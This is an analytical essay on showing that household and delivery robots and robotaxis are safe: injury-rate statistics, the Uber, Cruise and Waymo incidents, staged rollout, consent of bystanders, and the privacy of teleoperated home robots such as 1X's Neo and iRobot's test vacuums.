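The first row matches Figure's pilot at BMW. Even if nobody was hurt, those hours cannot rule out a rate of one serious injury in about 417 hours, or roughly one every ten weeks of full-time work. The robot may be far safer than that, but other evidence would be needed to show it. The second row matches the operating hours that Agility reports for all its customers, again assuming no serious injuries. A single injury raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet in the last row would then need 4.7 million hours, or 16 years.

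Collecting this evidence also puts people at risk. If the robots' true rate is one serious injury per million hours, they will seriously injure three people on average during the three million hours. A limit on minor harm takes much less time to test. To rule out a rate above one bruise per 10,000 hours, the same 100 robots need 30,000 hours without a bruise, which takes 38 days. A developer who builds an arm too light and slow to break a bone therefore needs far fewer test hours, provided that the physical limit holds whatever the policy does.

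### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that future hours will resemble past ones and that somebody records every injury. In a home, a bruise may go unreported. The developer also has to decide in advance when the count starts and ends. If the count starts just after the last accident, almost any robot can build up a clean record.

The assumption of independence fails when robots share their surroundings. A hundred robots in one warehouse encounter the same floor, staff and lighting. If low winter sun through one window blinds their cameras, a July without incidents doesn't show that they will be safe in December, however many robots were working.

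The formula also ignores everything the developer knew before the count began. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that already justify some confidence in it, and that the realistic question is how much driving adds to that confidence. In one simple version of this reasoning, design evidence such as force limits and tested brakes is worth m clean hours, and the upper bound becomes

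λ ≈ 3/(m + n).

If engineers judge the design evidence (m) to be worth two million hours, the robot needs only another million. But a 1,250-hour pilot then improves the bound by less than 0.1%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the engineers' judgement. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence people had beforehand.

### Why a learning robot's hours count for less

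On the strictest view, the count of hours without a serious injury restarts with every update, because the robot is then running a different policy. If a hundred robots receive a new version every week, together they log 5,600 hours with each version. Even if those hours pass without a serious injury, they only rule out rates above about one serious injury per 1,900 hours. In AgiBot's 16-robot experiment, a version could be out of date after a single attempt.

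The strictest view is too harsh for a small update that leaves most behaviour unchanged, but a small change to θ can still cause a large change in behaviour in a rare situation that ordinary tests may never include, such as a child crawling under the table. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a dangerous fault that the developer's tests miss. With weekly updates, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. A developer that updates often therefore needs evidence about how well its checks catch bad updates, as well as about the current version.

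Evidence about the parts of a robot that do not learn stays valid for longer. If the brakes, force limits and safety filter stay the same, their test results still apply after a policy update, though the new policy may put them in situations the tests did not cover. This is another reason not to let the safety system learn.

Like an update, a new site can make a robot's earlier safety record less relevant. A robot that has worked safely on a dry factory floor may slip in a kitchen, and a policy tested only around trained adults has no record with toddlers. Far fewer hours count as evidence when people are rarely close to the robot. If someone was within its reach for 1% of a 1,250-hour pilot, the robot spent 12.5 hours near people, and a clean record rules out only injury rates above about one per four hours of close contact. If a barrier kept everyone out, the pilot provides no direct evidence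 about contact.

Fleet learning can also spread one fault to every robot overnight. Suppose an update contains a fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 hours of operation. A single robot working eight hours a day would take 3.4 years on average to reveal the fault. A thousand robots would work 8,000 hours a day between them, so they would probably reveal it within a few days. But if the developer then took a week to find the cause and kept the robots running, about six more people would be injured.

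### How many miles a driverless car would need

Driverless cars are the best precedent because they have already gone through testing, public release and expansion, and governments keep detailed records of human crashes to compare them with. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

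| What the cars would have to demonstrate | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

All the figures use 95% confidence, and the first row is the rule of three again. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which gives

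n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements need enormous distances. An improvement of 5% in deaths would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

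Meeting the existing federal vehicle standards does not show that an automated car drives safely. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that the standards do not address automated driving, so a car could comply with all of them and still drive into a wall.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The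 NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

A supervised hour is worth less than it appears if the supervisor is bored or has too little time to act. Boredom probably gets worse as the robot gets better. After crashes involving partly automated cars, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* called for a performance standard for monitoring drivers' attention. It also asked regulators to verify that safeguards stop these systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for. Both would be sensible requirements for supervised robots in homes.

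*A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet as it began to pull over. Cruise's crash report left out the dragging. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the business.

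Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier that hooked onto it. The car kept moving and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov uses the two cases to argue that robotaxi companies do not learn enough from one another's failures. The same hazard could easily arise with a robot arm, because a policy that continues its task after an unexpected contact may drag a trapped sleeve or hand.

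### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the largest record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths, but a fleet passes that test only if nobody dies. Bauranov counts two deaths in the first 200 million miles, a slightly lower rate than human drivers'. With two deaths, however, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 6.3 divided by the miles driven, or 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate. At least one death in the federal data is also weak evidence of how the car drove. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. A decade after Kalra and Paddock's report, Waymo still has too few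 miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The second figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this difference. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine such crashes, the reduction would still be about 84%.

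Bias in the comparison is a bigger worry than chance. Waymo chose the human benchmark, adjusted it for the streets its cars use and left out freeways. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) is an independent study of the first 50 million driverless miles, up to 2024. Researchers at IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, removed incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. So a good record in one place only partly predicts the record in another.

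Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection affects what gets credit for the safety gain, but it matters less to someone crossing the street, who benefits either way. The record also covers only Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors do not, so IIHS could count 50 crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either. Bauranov adds that Tesla's crash descriptions in the federal database are redacted.

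### School buses

A robot can perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in one specific situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In December 2025, after Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing such buses, the company recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that, according to the Austin school district, the violations continued after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week.

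Evidence about a robot has to cover its remote staff as well as its policy, because both can contribute to a failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Retraining the car's policy would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

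In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query concerns whether the 2025 recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The school bus incidents barely affect Waymo's injury statistics, but they involve children who may be about to cross the road. Keeping the cars away from schools during school bus hours until Waymo had demonstrated a fix would have been a modest restriction with a clear benefit.

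Federal agencies are also investigating a crash outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from between vehicles. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from the company's own model, and it compares reactions only after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining whether the car should have behaved differently there.

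### Adding freedom in stages

In a staged roll-out, the developer gives the robot more freedom in steps and writes down beforehand what evidence each step requires. The table-clearing robot might start in empty rented homes, then move to ten occupied homes with plastic plates and a supervisor in the room. Later it might work in the same homes with a remote supervisor, and only then handle glass. If the developer changes several things at once, the robot's earlier hours of operation become less relevant, and the developer will struggle to tell which change caused a new problem.

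Before a new policy controls anything, the developer can run it in what the car industry calls shadow mode. The old policy moves the robot while the new one receives the same sensor readings and proposes movements. The software records these proposals but does not carry them out, so nobody is exposed to the new policy's mistakes. Engineers can then review every disagreement between the two policies and count how often the safety filter would have blocked the new one.

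Shadow mode can reveal that a new policy would have swung the arm at a child, but not what would have happened next, because the old policy still controls the robot. If the new policy would have put a plate down 5 centimetres further to the left, the next camera image still shows the plate where the old policy put it. The new policy never has to recover from its own errors, and people never react to its movements, so it still needs a supervised trial on a few robots afterwards.

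Near misses provide evidence much sooner than injuries do. Useful ones to record include emergency stops near people, contact forces above a limit, supervisors' interventions and large corrections by the safety filter. With 20 robots working eight hours a day, a developer can rule out a rate above one near miss per 1,000 hours after about 19 days without one. However, developers usually don't know how many near misses correspond to one injury, and a change that prevents frequent small bumps may do nothing about a rare fall.

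Companies may also have reasons to keep near misses quiet. In American aviation, pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976, without fear of punishment. Bauranov proposes a similar system for driverless cars, and wants NHTSA to collect reports of remote takeovers, sensor failures and emergency braking as well as crashes. If one company has a serious failure, he wants the others to be required to test for it. This would suit robots too, especially since several makers may build on similar models. Regulators should be careful about ranking companies by the number of reports, because a higher number can mean either more danger or better reporting.

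Rollback means returning the robots to an earlier version of the policy. It works best if the developer sets the trigger in advance, such as any contact with a person above the force limit, because staff under commercial pressure will otherwise be tempted to wait for more data. But the old version may have the same fault, so the developer should also be ready to take freedom away by slowing the arm or bringing back the supervisor. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star, although federal data showed no incidents of this kind in Phoenix. Robot developers should follow this precedent and be willing to withdraw a freedom before anyone gets hurt.

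### Does waiting cost lives?

Demanding strict evidence can also do harm by delaying a machine that would have saved lives. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars on the market when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every one. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company and states that he did not influence the work.

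The argument depends first on the activity already being deadly. Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2016, so even a small improvement saves many lives, but clearing a table kills almost nobody. Suppose people doing household chores seriously injure someone else once in ten million hours, and an early robot does so once in a million hours. Each million hours of early robot work then adds 0.9 injuries. Even a perfect robot would later prevent only 0.1 injuries per million hours, so it would have to work nine million hours to offset each million hours of early robot work. Home robots could still save people time or help them live independently, but those benefits rarely justify risking a serious injury. Some factory work is different, because lifting heavy loads or working beside a press already injures people.

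When it is introduced, the machine also has to be safer than the person it replaces. Waymo's cars seem to meet this condition comfortably for injuries. There is no comparable evidence for any home robot, and no human benchmark either, because nobody records injuries per hour of clearing tables. Factories do record injuries, so a manufacturer could at least compare a robot with the workers it would replace.

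Even for cars, Kalra and Groves's threshold is hard to verify. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock. That is far more than any company can drive before a large release. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for telling when a car had become safer than a human driver. A regulator following the 10% rule would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and judgement.

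Another premise is that public use makes the machine improve faster. This is plausible, but the gain has to be large enough to outweigh the early harm. Waymo achieved its record with about 4,000 cars, which suggests that large improvements do not require mass adoption. Robots can also practise in rented homes and behind barriers. Corso expects robots to meet far more unexpected situations in homes than cars do on roads. Practice in real homes may therefore be more valuable, but what a robot learns in one home may also be less useful in the next.

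Kalra and Groves's totals also leave out how the public may react and whether the pedestrians at risk agreed to the experiment. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and what happened to Cruise makes that warning credible. She suggested a safety threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

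The case for releasing a robot early is strongest when it takes over the whole of a factory task that already injures workers, and a barrier keeps people away from it. The barrier makes an early start acceptable, but the hours the robot works behind it are not evidence that the factory can safely remove the barrier.

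## What must the people around a learning robot agree to?

People near a robot become part of its trial when it is tested in a home or on a pavement, whereas a barrier keeps bystanders out of a factory robot's trial. Medical researchers have long had rules about what they may do to one person to learn something that helps others. Some philosophers of technology think that developers of new machines need similar rules, because they also experiment on the public, usually without asking.

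### New technology as an experiment on society

In 1983, Martin and Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* described engineering as a form of social experimentation. Ibo van de Poel turned the idea into a set of conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, met this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. A household robot that is still learning meets it too, since nobody knows how often such robots injure people.

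Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. A robot maker could decide today to do without remote operators, for example, but would find this much harder once a million customers relied on them. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology in small steps, watch what happens and correct mistakes. The usual response is to try to predict the effects better, but he expects surprises however good the predictions are.

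Small steps can still hurt people, so he looked to medicine for ethical limits. He went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and part of the American rules on human research, article by article. Four principles covered almost all the obligations he found: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He then adapted the obligations to technology, which produced 16 conditions. These matter most for a learning robot:

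| Condition | What it could mean for the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|
| Contain risks as far as reasonably possible | Slow, light arms and plastic plates |
| Scale up deliberately | Ten homes before a hundred, with time to study the results |
| Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment | Families can manage without the robot if the developer recalls it |
| Inform people, give them influence and let them withdraw | Anyone in the room can stop the robot |
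| Share hazards and benefits fairly | The people within reach of the arm also gain something |

Under another condition, developers may experiment on society only when they have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. Figure's robot, which still fails at nearly half its chores in rented homes, does not yet meet this condition.

Commercial plans can also conflict with careful scaling. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers reserved 10,000 of the company's household robots within five days, and 1X plans to raise production to more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. If the first hundred homes reveal a problem, slowing down will disappoint thousands of waiting customers.

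The framework's main weakness is its reliance on the word "reasonable". Van de Poel does not say how much containment is enough or how to weigh one condition against another, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them. He intends the list to guide public debate, not as a checklist. That makes it useful for identifying what a company has neglected, but a developer still needs numerical limits on injuries before deciding to put a robot in a home.

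### When an ethics committee has a say

A university researcher who wants to put a robot in ten homes and study the families normally needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The committee checks that the researcher has minimised the risks, chosen participants fairly and arranged for informed consent. A company that puts the same robot in the same homes may not need this approval.

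The Common Rule, the main set of American rules for research on people, covers studies that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company that pays for a trial to improve its own product usually falls outside it. The trial may still need review if the company works with a university, because many universities review all their researchers' studies of people, whoever pays. A trial with a medical purpose may also need review, because the Food and Drug Administration generally requires a review board for clinical studies of medical devices, even if a company funds them. A few states go further, including Maryland, which applies the federal rules to privately funded research too.

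These boundaries have little to do with how much a trial intrudes on people. A student who interviews ten families about their robot may need a committee's approval, while a company can film those families for a year without it. The company must still obey product safety, consumer and privacy law, and the European Union has separate rules for testing some AI systems in real-world conditions. But none of these rules guarantees that an independent person will read the consent form before a family does. Developers can hire a private review board, and should do so before a home trial, since it costs little compared with building the robots.

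### The buyer

The buyer is the easiest person to ask for consent, because they are an adult, the company knows who they are, and they benefit from the robot. But their consent is less meaningful if they are poorly informed.

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers of the household robot Neo accept the company's privacy policy along with the terms. The terms describe the advertised features as a general illustration, not a warranty. The October 2025 version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers payments, cookies and job applications, but doesn't mention video or sound that a robot records at home. Its section on children is about visitors to the website.

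A pre-order doesn't commit the buyer to much. They can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to place an order, and they must accept separate terms of sale before they receive a robot. Because those later terms are the ones that matter for consent, 1X should show them to buyers, along with a privacy notice about the robot itself, while the deposit is still refundable.

Even a careful buyer may lack the information a rational person would want about an experimental technology because, as van de Poel points out, it may not exist yet. Patients in drug trials usually face this problem to a lesser degree. The developer can at least describe the uncertainty in a notice, perhaps explaining that the robots have worked for 30,000 hours in employees' homes without seriously injuring anyone, but that this record cannot rule out a rate of one serious injury per 10,000 hours. The notice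 should also cover how often a person will control the robot and what the robot has broken so far.

A developer is still responsible for the people around its robot after they sign an agreement. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor likewise remains responsible for a patient who has agreed to take part in research. The developer knows much more than its customer about how strong the robot's arm is, so it should not treat the customer's agreement as permission to skip a safety test.

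Many developers begin with their own employees. 1X has been sending its first production robots to staff for testing at home. Employees understand the robot better than customers do, but they may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. Their partners and children may know nothing about robotics. A developer should therefore ask each adult in the home separately and not let the employee's manager learn who refused.

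### Children, guests, cleaners and people with dementia

An owner cannot consent for everyone who enters the home. A dinner guest may learn about the robot only on arrival, when it feels rude to object. The owner can mention it in the invitation and switch it off if anyone hesitates, which leaves only a few minutes of washing up to do by hand. Guests also need a way to stop the robot themselves that doesn't require an account or the owner's voice. Unplugging the router may not cut off a remote operator, since 1X's product page for its *NEO* robot lists 5G as well as wifi.

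Medical researchers generally ask parents for permission to study their children and also seek the agreement of any child old enough to understand. A toddler cannot discuss data retention but can cry or hide from a robot, and adults should treat either as a refusal. Van de Poel would exclude vulnerable people from an experiment, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. A small child gains almost nothing from having the table cleared, so early trials should take place in homes without small children, or at least while the children are out.

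A cleaner or carer depends on the robot's owner for pay. If she has to choose between working beside the robot's camera and losing a client, her agreement doesn't mean much. The fairest arrangement is for the owner to switch the robot off during her shift without being asked.

Consent is harder to settle for people with dementia, some of whom could benefit most from a household robot. It might fetch a dropped walking stick or help them stay in their own home. But a person with dementia may understand the robot in the morning and be frightened of it by evening, or forget each day that it is there. A relative may have legal authority to agree on their behalf, but that agreement should not override the person's own reaction if they shout at the robot months later. The developer should treat distress as a withdrawal of consent each time it occurs, and instruct remote operators to end the session.

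People in the home may also need protection from the owner. 1X advertises that owners can pilot Neo "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. An owner could use this to check on an elderly parent, or to watch a partner or lodger. Barring the robot from certain rooms does not protect these people if the owner chooses the rooms. The robot should therefore signal clearly whenever anyone, including its owner, controls it remotely.

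### Why nobody can ask a whole street

Individual consent is impractical on a street. A delivery robot's developer cannot find everyone who might pass it, and van de Poel also objects that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everybody else. If 1,000 people use a street and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

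Some risks also affect other people. A resident who accepts a robot with a large battery accepts a fire risk on behalf of the neighbours, whereas a patient who agrees to try a new drug mostly takes the risk alone.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested spreading the necessary information widely and letting a group that represents the people affected consent for them. Van de Poel points out that if the group must be unanimous, each member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the people who voted against have not consented. He therefore drops the requirement of individual consent and asks instead that people be informed and that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment.

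Operators could give notice by putting a label on each robot with their name, a telephone number, and a plain statement of whether the robot records and whether a person is driving it. This would let people complain to the right company, but it wouldn't give them much choice, because most would read the label when the robot was already 2 metres away.

Local approval can come earlier. The broadcaster KQED describes a resolution in a San Francisco Bay Area county to create permits for humanoid robots. Its sponsor, Mueller, wanted the county to use the permits to track where companies introduce the robots and to assess fires, job losses and other risks. This would be useful, since a public agency cannot investigate robots it doesn't know about. But the process would count as approval only if the county could hear residents, refuse an application and reconsider a permit after the first few months.

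A majority can still impose a robot on the few people who bear most of the danger, such as wheelchair users on a narrow pavement, so van de Poel adds a right to withdraw and protections for vulnerable groups. A pedestrian who has to cross the road to avoid a robot is not really free to refuse it. A better rule would require the robot to give way, keep some streets or hours free of robots, and let people have footage of themselves deleted. Somebody must also be able to enforce the refusal. The Austin school district tried to withdraw on behalf of children when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school journeys, and the company responded by defending its safety record.

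If someone is hurt, van de Poel wants the harm reversed or, if that is impossible, compensated. A passer-by who trips over a delivery robot gained nothing from the delivery, so the operator should pay quickly, without disputing which version of its policy the robot was running. But compensation cannot justify a risk that the developer could have avoided.

None of these substitutes is as good as consent, so the physical risk should be lower where people have less choice. An adult who has bought a robot and read its safety record may accept the occasional bruise, but a robot that might break a stranger's wrist should not practise on the pavement, because passers-by have not agreed to any risk.

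### How Expert Mode works

A robot can also wrong people without touching them, because it carries cameras and microphones through private rooms. The most discussed example is 1X's "Expert Mode", in which an employee remotely controls the Neo robot in its owner's home.

1X describes Neo as autonomous by default. For a chore Neo has not learned, the owner can schedule a session in which an expert guides the robot remotely while it learns. 1X also says that light rings on the robot's ears show its status. Press accounts of the company's promises give more detail, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* is the fullest.

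The owner picks a time for the session. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, cannot connect until the owner lets them in with a voice command or the app. While the expert is connected, the rings on the robot's ears change colour. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about the height of an adult's eyes. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark places that the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom.

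These controls leave gaps. SMARTmania points out that blurring someone's face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear through the robot as well as see, so they may overhear an argument in the next room even when the software blurs the picture. The coloured rings inform only people who know what the colours mean, so a spoken announcement that a person has connected would tell a guest more.

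Where the blurring happens also matters. If the robot blurs the video before sending it, the company never receives a clear picture. If the software blurs only what the operator sees in the headset, the company could still store a clear copy and use it for training. Owners should ask 1X which it does.

1X's position on training data is not entirely consistent. According to The Jerusalem Post, chief executive Bernt Børnich said that 1X would ask people who pre-ordered to let operators look into their homes, and that it could not improve the product without their data. SMARTmania reports that he calls this a kind of social contract, but also that sharing is optional and the robot works without it. These statements are compatible if 1X asks everyone and accepts refusals. But an owner who refuses to share data might still need an expert for most chores, and the expert would have to see the room.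 Live access and storage for training should therefore require separate permissions.

Remote control is likely to be common at first. In an early demonstration for journalists, a person controlled Neo's every movement, and the robot took more than a minute to fetch water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* notes that the robot is not allowed to pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. That rule is a sensible way to limit physical risk, but it does not protect privacy.

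No customer is confirmed to have tried Expert Mode at home. In April 2026, 1X wrote that it was prioritizing its own staff for home testing and promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. In October, Market Business News still described deliveries as planned, and in November SMARTmania wrote about the first owners in the future tense. Everything known about Expert Mode in customers' homes is therefore a promise, and there is no record of how owners use it or how often the safeguards fail.

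### Tau's cleaning visits

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, already sends robots to customers. *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (Stone, 2026) reports that the company made the service public at the end of July 2026 and charges selected applicants $30 an hour. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty bins and clear light clutter, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. They do not climb ladders, work outdoors or handle biohazards, medication or cash. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* also lists deep cleaning, such as scrubbing grout.

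KQED reports, citing Tau's website, that remote human operators supervise the cleaning. "Supervise" could mean watching a robot that acts by itself or steering it for most of the visit. The difference matters to customers who want to know what they are paying for, but it matters less for privacy because the operator has to see the room either way.

Live video therefore has to leave the home. A company might delete it after the visit, keep it to settle complaints about broken belongings, or train on it for years. Before customers let the robot in, they should get a written statement from Tau of what it does with the video, whether the recording includes sound, and who else may see it.

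In return, customers get cleaning that may be less cheap than it looks. If the robot works at a third of a person's speed, a job that takes a human cleaner one hour takes the robot three and costs the customer $90. The price also leaves Tau little room for profit if one local operator watches each robot, because San Francisco's minimum wage alone is over $19 an hour. Tau may expect its costs to fall, or may value the publicity and the practice. Customers should know if they are helping to develop the robot.

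Tau's policy requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit. This is sensible, because the adult can free the robot if it gets stuck in a corner or tell the operator that a child has woken up. It also makes the customer an unpaid safety supervisor, so Tau should at least show them how to stop the robot. However, a short visit is easier to consent to than a robot that stays in the house permanently, because flatmates can go out for the afternoon and the household can cancel the next visit if it dislikes the first.

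### The photographs from iRobot's test vacuums

The best-known privacy failure of a household robot happened even though the company had signed consent. In 2020, iRobot tested development versions of its Roomba J7, a vacuum cleaner with a front camera. The company asked employees and paid volunteers to help gather data, Pringle (2023) reports. They signed agreements that recordings would go back to iRobot for training, according to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*. Entrepreneur reports that the company warned them to keep anything sensitive out of the rooms where the robots worked.

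iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a company that hires workers around the world to label data. The labellers mark what each picture contains, so that a network can learn to recognise a sofa or a cable. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes how gig workers in Venezuela, who could see people's faces, shared at least 15 images in social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and others showed a minor. The groups were private ones on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022), which summarised the magazine's first report in December 2022.

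About a dozen testers later complained that iRobot had misled them. They knew the robot in their home had a camera, but according to IAPP's *Roomba beta testers claim iRobot misled them about personal data usage* (2023), they did not believe they had agreed to let a global chain of contractors see what it recorded. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the company had sold no customer data and that testers were not customers. That may have reassured owners of ordinary Roombas, but it did not address the complaint of the testers, who had trusted the company with more. iRobot also ended its contract with the labelling provider.

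The consent form covered the recording but left out most of what happened afterwards. A tester who expected a few engineers in Massachusetts to review floor plans might well have agreed to that but refused to let strangers abroad see her bathroom. The warning about sensitive things also put the burden on testers when it belonged with the company. Someone who lives with a vacuum cleaner for three weeks will forget about the camera at some point, but the company could have blurred people or deleted bathroom images before sending anything out.

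Even a very low leak rate can expose people when robots collect many images. HotHardware reports that Scale AI received more than two million images from iRobot, so the 15 known leaks amount to fewer than 1 in 130,000. A robot that keeps one image a second for four hours a day would collect 130,000 images in about nine days. The safest way to prevent a leak is to collect fewer images and remove people from those that are kept.

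The case also shows what to ask about newer robots. Expert Mode has rules for the employee who watches live, but in iRobot's trial the leak came from people who labelled stored images later. A buyer needs to know whether outside contractors will see the recordings, in which countries they work, and whether they can copy the images. (The pay and working conditions of these workers also matter, partly because a company that treats labelling as disposable gig work has less control over what happens to the pictures.)

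### Is a lower price a fair exchange for home data?

Companies argue that people benefit from trading some privacy for a robot's help. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a more useful robot. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded Cruise and now runs a home-robot company, has pointed out that people gave up some privacy to use Airbnb and Uber because the services were convenient and cheap, according to The Robot Report. BGR mentions another common defence, that people already let housekeepers and plumbers into their homes.

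The comparison with a housekeeper works fairly well for live supervision. A housekeeper also sees the unmade bed, and the owner may know nothing about her when she first arrives. But she doesn't usually record the visit, and nobody can hack and copy her memory. Guests can also see that she is in the room. Vogt is probably right that many people will accept the exchange, but that is a prediction about sales and doesn't show that the exchange is fair.

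TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports 1X's assurances that it will not sell customers' data or use it to build profiles of them, and that owners can opt out. But it quotes a critic who considers training on home data nearly impossible to undo. Each recording the policy learns from slightly changes the numbers in θ, and later recordings change the same numbers again. Deleting the video leaves those changes in place. To remove them reliably, the developer would have to retrain from a version that had never used the video, which is expensive to do for every customer who changes their mind. It could instead leave deleted recordings out of the next full training run and tell customers when that will happen.

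It is also unclear how much of a discount customers get. Neo costs $20,000 to buy, and Fortune (2025) reports that the monthly subscription requires a six-month commitment. Early buyers who share data will therefore pay a lot and also give the robot a home to practise in. They may get a better robot later, but so may people who buy one next year and share no data.

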